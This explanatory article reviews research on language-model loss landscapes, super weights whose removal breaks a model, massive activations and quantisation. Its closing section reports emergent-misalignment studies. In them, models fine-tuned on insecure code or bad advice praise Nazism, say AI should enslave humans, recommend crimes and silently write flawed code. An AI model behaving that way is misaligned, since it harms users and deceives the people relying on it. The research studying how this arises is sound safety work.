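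Larger peak learning rates also needed longer warm-ups. The best warm-up length grew roughly in proportion to the peak rate up to about 0.004, where it was 1,024 updates, and it was still 1,024 at 0.008. The spikes persisted when AdamW was replaced with Muon, a more stable algorithm, which suggests that AdamW's start-up behaviour is not the cause. The argument has a gap, because the limit for AdamW depends on the rescaled Hessian, but the plotted eigenvalues are those of the ordinary Hessian.

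### The edge of stability

In earlier experiments on small networks, sharpness rose during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, used plain gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all the training examples for every update. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs.

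With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the formula predicts, and after about 215 updates the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. After that, the loss went on falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, whereas in a true bowl the swings would have kept growing. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In another run they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new limit of 300.

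Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. In VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to follow the slope almost exactly. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates, compared with 329 updates at a rate of 0.16.

Zhou and colleagues' result probably differs partly because of the training method. The transformer design that language models use isn't enough to explain the difference, because Cohen and colleagues saw the same rise in sharpness in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Most training, including Zhou and colleagues', estimates the gradient from a random batch of text at each update. Cohen and colleagues report that with this method sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, and that small batches and high learning rates steer training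 towards flatter regions. They also found that sharpness rises less in wider networks.

The two groups' runs may also have started on opposite sides of the limit. In Cohen and colleagues' runs, the sharpness started below the limit and rose to it. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the jump after the first update may have put the sharpness above it. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks that started above the limit sometimes jumped to a flatter region where training was stable at the same learning rate. If this also happens in language models, large steps help to cause the early flattening, and a warm-up does more than delay the high learning rate until the flattening is over. Zhou and colleagues' main sharpness curves aren't enough to test this, because they all come from runs with the same peak learning rate, about 0.001. Repeating the measurement with a very small learning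 rate would show whether the landscape flattens without large steps.

### Batch size and the shape of the basin

Later in training, batch size strongly affects the landscape. Zhou and colleagues trained their 170-million-weight model for 20,480 updates with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches led to deeper basins, with a lower loss at the bottom, and smaller batches led to wider basins.

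Their explanation is that a gradient computed from a batch is a noisy estimate of the true one, and a smaller batch makes it noisier. The overall noise τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If training ran long enough to settle, the probability of finding the model in a particular basin would be proportional to exp(−F/τ), where

F = L* + (τ/2) log det H

Here L* is the loss at the bottom of the basin, and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This sum is smaller for a flatter basin. Training favours the basin with the lowest F.

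In a hypothetical example, one basin is 0.01 deeper than a second, but the second has half the curvature in 100 directions. Halving a curvature lowers its logarithm by 0.69, so the flatter basin has an advantage of τ/2 × 69, or about 35τ. When τ is 0.001, this advantage is 0.035, which outweighs the difference in depth. When τ is 0.0001, it is 0.0035, which does not. A tenfold increase in batch size would be enough to lower τ from the first value to the second.

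If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, then dividing the learning rate by 16 should have the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16. The two changes did produce almost identical loss curves, as did dividing the rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4. Dividing the rate by 4 alone gave a different curve. Zhou and colleagues also tried starting with small batches and enlarging them whenever progress slowed. This run used about a quarter as many tokens as one with 7.8-million-token batches throughout, and reached nearly the same final loss.

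The comparison of basins is less convincing than the comparison of loss curves. Every run had the same number of updates, so the model with the largest batches saw about 160 billion tokens and the one with the smallest saw about 10 billion. Some of the extra depth may come from more data. The formula also assumes that the learning rate is vanishingly small, which the paper lists as a limitation, and that every eigenvalue is positive.

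### The river valley

Another picture explains why the loss drops so quickly when developers lower the learning rate. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a schedule that keeps the learning rate high for most of the run and then reduces it rapidly. The loss stays higher than under more gradual schedules until the reduction begins, then falls sharply and often ends up lower.

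"Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates: A River Valley Loss Landscape Perspective" conjectures that the landscape resembles a steep valley with a gently descending river at the bottom. In this picture, the loss is the height of the river at the model's position plus the model's height above the river on the hillside. A high learning rate moves the model quickly downstream, but noise in the gradient throws it from one hillside to the other. Lowering the rate lets the model settle near the river, so the loss falls and reveals the progress the model had already made downstream.

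A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. The hillside has a curvature of 100, the river has a slope of 0.1, and the gradient across the valley has added random noise with a variance of 40. The model starts on the river at a loss of 3.00.

| Training | River height | Height above river | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 updates at 0.001 | 2.99 | 0.01 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 updates at 0.01 | 2.90 | 0.20 | 3.10 |
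| 1,000 updates at 0.01, then 50 at 0.001 | 2.90 | 0.01 | 2.91 |

After 1,000 updates, the run with the higher learning rate looks worse, although it has gone ten times as far downstream. Fifty small updates remove nearly all the height above the river, while the river hardly falls in that time.

The drop in the loss is weak evidence for the valley picture, because Wen and colleagues devised the picture to explain it. They found better evidence by measuring the loss along the straight line between two sets of weights saved at different times in the same training run. When both sets came from the period of high learning rate, the loss was lower between them than at the ends, as expected for a line crossing a valley. When both came from the period when the learning rate was falling, the loss declined smoothly from the earlier set to the later one.

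They suggest that a model moves along the river as it learns to predict tokens that the context nearly determines, such as those that complete a fact, and that tokens with many plausible alternatives create the steep hillsides. They demonstrated this in a toy model in which each token depends only on the previous one. They also tested the training schedule on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, but a schedule can work well even if the landscape has some other shape.

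Zhou and colleagues attribute the late drop in loss to the model moving towards deeper basins, whereas in the river valley account the model only has to descend within its current valley. Both accounts predict that a larger batch should act like a lower learning rate. The speed of the drop seems to fit the river valley account better, since finding a new basin would probably take longer than descending a nearby slope.

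### Does longer training make models more fragile?

Chen and colleagues found that the basin around a small GPT-2 model, the same one they used to test training with noise, widened steadily during pre-training. They suggest that training a model for longer than usual, even after the loss has almost stopped improving, may make it more robust to later fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. They did not see this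 decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

All the OLMo-1B versions came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained many small models from scratch, each with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. They then added random noise to the weights and measured the rise in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer.

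| | Chen and colleagues | Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 127 million | 15 to 90 million |
| Training text | OpenWebText | C4 |
| Tokens per weight | up to about 160 | about 130 to 4,300 (30-million model) |
| Models compared | one run at several times | separate runs of different lengths |
| Noise | same size for every weight | scaled to the spread of the starting weights |
| Result | basin widens | same noise does more damage |

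The choice of perplexity doesn't explain the disagreement. The same rise in loss raises perplexity less when the starting loss is lower, so using perplexity should make the longer-trained models look less fragile.

The length of training might explain it. Chen and colleagues' run ended at 160 tokens per weight, which is about where Springer and colleagues' main series began. Springer and colleagues also found that early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows. Its perplexity after noise is added therefore falls at first and rises only later, and the rise starts sooner with more noise.

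In that early period, a basin can become wider by one measure and steeper by another. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 and a curvature of 1, and further training changes these to 3.2 and 1.5. The distance at which the loss reaches 5 grows from 1.41 to 1.55, so the basin looks wider, but the rise in loss after a step of length 1 also grows, from 0.5 to 0.75. If more training then brings the loss to 3.1 and the curvature to 2.5, the distance shrinks to 1.23 and the rise reaches 1.25. This could reconcile the two results only if Chen and colleagues' basins look wider relative to a fixed level of loss, and not relative to their own lowest point.

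The learning rate is another possible explanation. Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero by the end of every run, and both the edge of stability and Zhou and colleagues' theory imply that a lower rate allows a sharper landscape. Noise tests on models trained for different lengths, with and without the final reduction, would separate this effect from that of longer training. Chen and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Springer and colleagues and do not resolve the conflict.

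Springer and colleagues found the same growing sensitivity when they replaced the noise with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best rate for each model only partly helped. On four of six fine-tuning datasets, longer pre-training still eventually increased the loss on text like the pre-training data, and on two it also made the model worse at the new task.

They also analyze a simple network of two matrices multiplied together, which learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s², but noise of size γ on the weights adds an error of about 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network. With a d of 100 and a γ of 0.05, the added error is 0.5s. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 then removes an error of 0.09 and adds one of 0.15, so the noisy network's error rises by 0.06. Longer training means learning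 weaker features, and beyond some point each new one increases the noisy network's error. Real language models are far more complicated, but this example shows that a network can become more fragile even when nothing goes wrong in training.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two networks trained separately usually end up with very different weights. According to the theory of mode connectivity, a path of low loss typically connects the two if the networks have more weights than they need. The path may have to curve, because the straight line between them can pass through weights with high loss.

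Two sets of weights can give a network the same outputs even when the weights halfway between them do not. For example, a small network might have two rectified units, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. The first has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so the network always outputs x. Swapping the units doesn't change the output. But halfway along the straight line between the original and swapped weights, every weight is 0, so the network always outputs 0.

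Adding a third, spare unit with an outgoing weight of 0 opens a path around this obstacle. The spare unit's incoming weight can change to 1 without affecting the output, and the unit can then gradually take over the first unit's outgoing weight. The first unit is now spare and can take over from the second in the same way, and the second can then take over from the third. The first two units have now swapped roles, and the output has remained x throughout.

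The evidence for mode connectivity in large language models is indirect. Chen and colleagues use mode connectivity in a conjecture about why basins are wide, but the conjecture is untested. Wen and colleagues found no loss barrier along straight lines between models, but the models at both ends of each line came from the same training run and shared most of their history. This result doesn't show that a low-loss path connects two language models trained from different random starts.

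### Directions with no curvature

Some directions in the weight landscape are completely flat, including those that rotate attention matrices without changing the output. The small GPT-2 model in Zhou and colleagues' experiments has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head works with lists of 64 numbers. A list of 64 numbers has 64 × 63 / 2, or 2,016, independent rotations, so the whole model has at least 290,304 flat directions.

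The formula that compares basins breaks down when an eigenvalue is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, handles such cases by using volume instead of curvature. The volume is that of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

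If the loss along one direction is x², the width of the region is proportional to the square root of ε, so the direction adds ½ to λ. If the loss is x⁴, the direction adds ¼, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the three widths shrink by factors of 100, 10 and 1. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has a coefficient of d/2. The coefficient is different from sharpness, because 100x² and 0.01x² have very different curvatures but both add ½.

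Calculating the volume directly is impossible for a large network, but the coefficient λ can be estimated by letting the weights move randomly near the minimum, with a small noise level τ. The loss then rises by about λτ on average, so dividing the average rise by τ gives an estimate of λ. This estimate depends on τ because a slightly curved direction looks flat unless the weights move far enough along it.

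For GPT-2, the rotations alone lower the maximum possible coefficient only from 62 million to about 61.9 million. A much lower value would require other flat directions, including any that depend on what the model has learned. The definition also assumes the model is at a minimum, but Granziol and Juarev estimated large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's model, which suggests that a large language model may not be at one.

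## One weight whose removal breaks the model

The damaging directions that Chen and colleagues found by search change billions of weights at once, but changing a single weight can ruin Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the model's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and it produced gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight.

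One measure of the damage was perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 6 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 6 equally likely ones. Another measure was performance on seven tests of language and knowledge, on which guessing would score about 30% on average. In one of these, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, so guessing scores almost nothing.

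| Llama-7B | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | Average accuracy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Super weight set to zero, its activation restored | 721 | 50.1% | 12.8% |

Removing the super weight raised the loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 1.74 to 7.10. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights raised it by only 0.07, even though some of them are larger than the super weight.

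Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors between 0 and 3. The best factor raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%, and in three other models the gain was 0.1 points or less. They chose each factor by its score on the same tests, so gains this small could be due to chance.

### Locating the weight

Every super weight they found is in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The block turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, X. A matrix W, called the down projection, then produces an output of the original length. Entry j of the output is

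Yⱼ = Σ Xₖ Wⱼₖ

Usually thousands of small products contribute to this sum. In an invented example, 10,000 products of about 0.001 with random signs add up to roughly 0.1. If another entry of X is 400 and its weight is 0.8, their product is 320, which makes up almost all of the output.

Yu and colleagues therefore looked for a layer where both X and the output contain a spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, counting from 0. The spikes are at entry 7003 of X and entry 3968 of the output, and the super weight connects them. The search needs only one prompt. After finding a weight, they set it to zero and searched again until the largest activations had mostly gone.

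Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B have one super weight each, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Most super weights are in layers 1 to 4, but OLMo-7B also has one in layer 24. Several super weights in a model often feed the same output entry, as all four in OLMo-7B do. The chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have theirs in the same places as the original models.

### From one weight to the next word

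The super weight's input is large before the weight multiplies it. The block computes X by multiplying two lists entry by entry, so an entry that is large in both becomes very large. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this as quadratic amplification. Doubling the part of the hidden state that points in a certain trigger direction roughly quadruples the result. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) identifies the trigger as the direction that a matrix approximation of the block stretches the most.

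The super weight amplifies the input further, which creates one huge value in the hidden state, usually at the first token. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the value stays there. Yu and colleagues found that it kept the same size and position in the later layers regardless of the prompt. When they removed the super weight, the value shrank by 75%.

Removal also shifted the model's probabilities towards common function words and punctuation. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%, so the loss on "cold" rose from 0.21 to at least 2.4. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses such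 words. But a model that could no longer use its context would also assign higher probabilities to common words, so the shift may be a symptom of the damage.

To test how much of the damage comes from the lost activation, they removed the weight and restored the activation by hand. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering a little over 40% of the loss. Two of the seven restored scores equal the original model's to the second decimal place, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721 and might be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. Either way, most of the damage must come from something other than the lost activation. The weight also acts on every other token, and restoring one value does not undo that.

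### Which models have super weights

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using coordinates from Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
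| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because the test only requires a model to give the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones, which a model can do even when it can no longer write a sentence.

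They also zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, which had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose these weights by size rather than by activation spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already found that large weights are mostly dispensable. These models may therefore still have super weights elsewhere.

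Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence of exceptions. Each layer in these models has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, adapted the spike search to several of these models. All had candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he removed them. Its super weights are in three experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Some spikes in the models he tested appeared with one demonstration prompt but not in the average over 100 varied prompts. By contrast, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 passages they tried.

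Wesel's examples of gibberish come from sampling at a temperature of 2.0, which makes improbable tokens much more likely. At ordinary settings, Qwen3-MoE without its super weights often ended its reply immediately. He suggests that most mixture-of-experts models lack super weights because their training spreads work across experts, whereas Qwen3-MoE balances the work over larger batches, which lets experts specialise more. He did not test this explanation. Large spikes remained in the models after he removed every candidate, so they may originate outside the down projection.

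Mixture-of-experts models can still depend heavily on a few components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a handful of experts are crucial in many open models, and that removing them particularly harms mathematical reasoning. Qwen3-MoE's three super weights are in the experts the paper had identified.

### Why random noise misses the weight

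Random noise changes every weight, including the super weights, but it changes them too little. In OLMo-1B, the largest weight that Subramanian and colleagues report is 0.83. The weights they ranked as super weights by size average 0.206, about 58 times as much as their neighbours. Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B, by comparison, tolerated noise of 0.001 per weight and could no longer program at 0.006. The models differ, but so do the magnitudes:

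- noise of 0.001 typically changes a weight of 0.206 by 0.5%
- noise of 0.006 typically changes it by 3%
- to bring it to zero, noise of 0.006 would have to be 34 standard deviations from its average, which in practice never happens

A neighbouring weight is only about 0.0035, which is smaller than the stronger noise. So when noise ruins a model, it probably does so by changing the many ordinary weights, while the super weights stay almost intact.

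Setting a weight of 0.206 to zero moves a model a distance of 0.206 in weight space. Adding random noise of 0.001 to each of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights moves it 0.001 × √1,280,000,000, or about 36. That is over 170 times as far, but the change to any one weight is only about 1/36,000 of the total distance. Even if both of OLMo-1B's super weights were as large as 0.83, removing them would move the model only 1.2.

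The loss curves sharply in this direction because the weight's input is very large. If an input is 1,000 times the usual size, a small change to its weight moves the output 1,000 times as far. Curvature grows with the square of this factor, so it would be roughly a million times as high. Subramanian and colleagues also argue that curvature is unusually high at these positions.

Their training experiments are consistent with this. They trained only the 100 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is chance level. Direct training of this kind changed the weights by 8% on average. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues found only two super weights in this model, so most of the 100 were probably just large. The experiment does not separate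 the effect of the two super weights from that of the other 98.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Yu and colleagues credit the discovery of the huge activations to Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who named them massive activations. They tend to occur together with attention sinks. In an attention layer, components called heads each divide a total attention of 1 among the current token and earlier ones, and collect information in those proportions. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which is then called an attention sink, although it contains little information they can use. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts one explanation, which is that a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its attention somewhere, and attention on the first token adds little to the result.

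*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains how a massive activation can produce a sink. Before attention, the model normalises each hidden state by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, a measure of their typical size. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1. The root mean square is about 16, so the large entry becomes about 64 and the others about 0.06. After normalisation, all tokens with such a spike look almost the same to the attention layer, and heads can learn to recognise the pattern.

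*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. A single entry in the first token's hidden state, normally 8.81, controls whether the massive activation forms. With the entry at −2.5 or above, the first token received about 89% of the attention in the next layer. At −7.5 or below, the massive activation disappeared and the share fell to about 46%, which is still a considerable attention sink.

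The sinks persisted when Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, contrary to their expectation. The normalisation step may explain this. If the spike in the example shrinks by 75%, from 1,000 to 250, the typical size falls to about 4, and the large entry is still 62 after division. The spike reaching the attention layer would therefore be almost unchanged.

The link between massive activations and attention sinks varies between models. In Qwen3-MoE, Wesel found that removing the super weights did reduce attention to the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. Holding the massive activations at zero or at their median also had different effects on attention across architectures. *The Life Cycle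 of a Massive Activation* describes a change to training that suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place, so sinks can exist without massive activations.

### Training models without massive activations

If heads put surplus attention on the first token, giving them another way to do nothing should make massive activations unnecessary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that massive activations do not form in models with explicit, learnable attention biases for this purpose.

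Another solution, gated attention, adds a gate that can scale down a head's output. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports weaker sinks and smaller massive activations in a gated version of Pythia-410M, and much smaller massive activations in a gated Qwen model with about a billion weights. The proposed explanation is that when many later tokens attend to the first token during training, their gradients all pass through it, and this concentration seems to encourage massive activations. The gate reduces each later token's contribution to the combined gradient.

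*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that sinks arise because attention must add up to 1. It attributes them to the sudden growth of the first token's hidden state in one layer, after which that state is similar for every input. The two explanations are compatible if the constraint on attention is why training favours a sink and the growth of the hidden state is how the model implements it.

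The training algorithm may matter too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* supports the view that the optimiser, more than the architecture, causes outliers to line up with single entries. AdamW uses a separate step size for each weight, which could favour changes along individual weights. Wesel speculates that Muon, which tends to produce fewer outliers, helped prevent super weights in one of his models. A model without massive activations should have little need for a weight that creates them, but confirming this would require the same removal test on gated models and on models trained with different optimisers.

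### Keeping one number precise

Developers compress models by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method divides the range from the smallest to the largest value into equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest one. Yu and colleagues' formula gives 127 steps for 8 bits, so values ranging from −1 to 1 have a step of about 0.016. Adding a single value of 1,000 increases the step to about 7.9, so all the values between −1 and 1 round to the same number.

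Yu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the massive activation with the median before rounding and restoring it afterwards. In OLMo-7B, simple 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, and protecting this one value brought it down to 7.80. In Llama-7B, rounding raised perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83, and protecting the value brought it down to 5.74. SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method that needs sample data, reached 5.71. In Mistral-7B, protecting the value lowered perplexity only from 5.32 to 5.31.

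For 4-bit weights, the method clips the largest values, rounds everything, and then restores the super weight at higher precision. This lets larger blocks of weights share one scale with less loss of accuracy, which saves space. Two established methods also protect the super weight without specifically identifying it. AWQ multiplies the super weight by 12 in Llama-7B before rounding, and SqueezeLLM includes it among the 0.05% of weights stored at higher precision.

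## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand bad examples from one subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects while leaving its ability to write intact, whereas setting a super weight to zero destroys that ability. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this effect of fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They call a model misaligned when its answers go against human values, for example by recommending a crime.

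### Insecure code and its controls

"Emergent Misalignment" describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests. Each reply in the training set contained code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. In reply to harmless questions, it also praised Nazi ideology, claimed that AI should enslave humans and recommended illegal acts.

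To measure this, they asked the model eight open questions many times and had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports a rate of 20% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 0% for the original. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the GPT-4o rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

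Three control groups narrowed down the cause. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it (for teaching, for instance), or to comply with harmful requests. Unlike the models trained to comply, the misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than the code itself.

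The effect also appeared in a base model, which had never had any safety training. The effect was stronger when a question resembled the training data in form. Asking for the answer as Python code raised its rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

### An adapter with a single direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built smaller test cases using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that Turner's team reached misalignment rates of up to 40% in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The rate rose with model size except in Gemma.

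One of their set-ups used an extremely small change to the model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a second matrix to it, which is the product of two thin ones. At rank 1 these are just two lists of numbers, a and b, and the layer's output becomes

Wx + b(a·x)

where x is the input. The adapter computes one number from the input, a·x, and adds b to the output in that proportion. It can push the output only along b, forwards or backwards. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. That such an adapter is enough shows that broad misalignment doesn't need a complicated change to the weights.

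### Does the change come suddenly?

Because the adapter had only two lists of numbers, Turner and colleagues could track its direction during training. They reported that the direction turned sharply within a narrow window of steps, along with a transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measure such a turn in *An Emergent Mirage*. At each step, they draw one arrow from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier and another to the weights five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is −1 if training moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses. They ignore very short arrows, whose direction is mostly noise.

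They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, then trained the model on good advice, and then on bad advice again. The cosine jumped at around step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no matching change in behaviour. In the later phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

This weakens the case for a reliable signature in the weights but doesn't rule one out. Rao and colleagues compared the cosine from the run with the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a run with a much larger adapter. Behaviour may also change later than the weights do. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour shifted well after the gradient norm peaked.

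Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, as the flatness of the basin floors did. The misalignment rate is a pass/fail score with a threshold at 30. The judge in Nadaf's experiments used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. Betley and colleagues also used a smoother measure, the probability that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave to misaligned answers. This probability changed quickly in the first 40 or so training steps, whether the code was secure or insecure. After that, it kept rising steadily with insecure code and levelled off or fell with secure code. However, a threshold can't explain a sharp turn in the adapter's weights, since those vary continuously.

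Studies differ on whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' runs, the model was still improving at its coding task while misalignment grew, and they doubted that stopping early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and that stopping early removed it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. In both studies, task learning came before misalignment, and the main difference is how much of the task was left to learn when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the GPT-4o result but found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible.

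### Why the broad solution may be easier to find

A model can fit examples of bad medical advice in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both fit the training examples, which cover no other subject, so the examples alone do not explain why training often produces something close to the second.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) explain this in terms of the loss landscape. They trained both a narrow and a general solution, then compared their efficiency (how low the loss gets for a given size of weight change) and stability (how well the loss holds up when the weights are perturbed). The general solution did better on both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the result by saying that the general solution was much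 easier to reach.

An invented example shows why efficiency matters. Suppose a change g in one direction makes advice worse on every subject, and a change n in a perpendicular direction makes only medical advice worse. A unit of g has three times the effect of a unit of n, and the training examples call for a total effect of 1. The loss is

L = (1 − 3g − n)²

Both g = 1/3 with n = 0 and g = 0 with n = 1 bring the loss to zero, but the second, narrow solution requires a weight change three times as large. The slope along g is always three times the slope along n, so training that starts from zero in small steps moves three times as far along g and stops at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1. By then, the model's advice on all other subjects has worsened by 0.9, although fitting the training data did not require this.

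One plausible reason for the difference in strength is that a narrow solution has to detect the subject as well as change the answer. With a rank-1 adapter, a·x would have to be large for medical questions and close to zero for all others. The general solution can apply nearly the same shift to the hidden state on every question, much like the constant shifts Gröger and colleagues used to adapt models to new tasks.

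The finding about stability is separate from the one about efficiency, because a more efficient solution need not be more stable. In the example, both solutions have the same curvature even though one is more efficient. If the general solution is also more stable, this is a second reason why training would favour it, since noisy gradients tend to steer models towards flatter regions.

These comparisons explain why training favours one of two existing solutions, but not why the model has a direction that worsens advice on every subject. They also don't rule out a better narrow solution that the researchers' method didn't find. The lengths of a and b are an imperfect measure too, because one list can be scaled up and the other down without changing their product, as with the layers of the image classifiers. A fair comparison has to use the product.

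Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, lowering the rate smoothly in some runs and repeatedly raising and lowering it in others. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The largest advantage they found shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, which suggests it was mostly chance. This fits the idea that a narrow solution is hard to reach, but all the runs started from the same weights and used similar training, and they accept that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum.

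### The slope and curvature towards misalignment

Nadaf examined the landscape around the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B. The first test used the first-order estimate to predict how a single training update would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the predicted increase was larger for insecure code than for the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, and ordinary chat produced a larger predicted increase than insecure code, so most of the initial slope is unrelated to bad intent.

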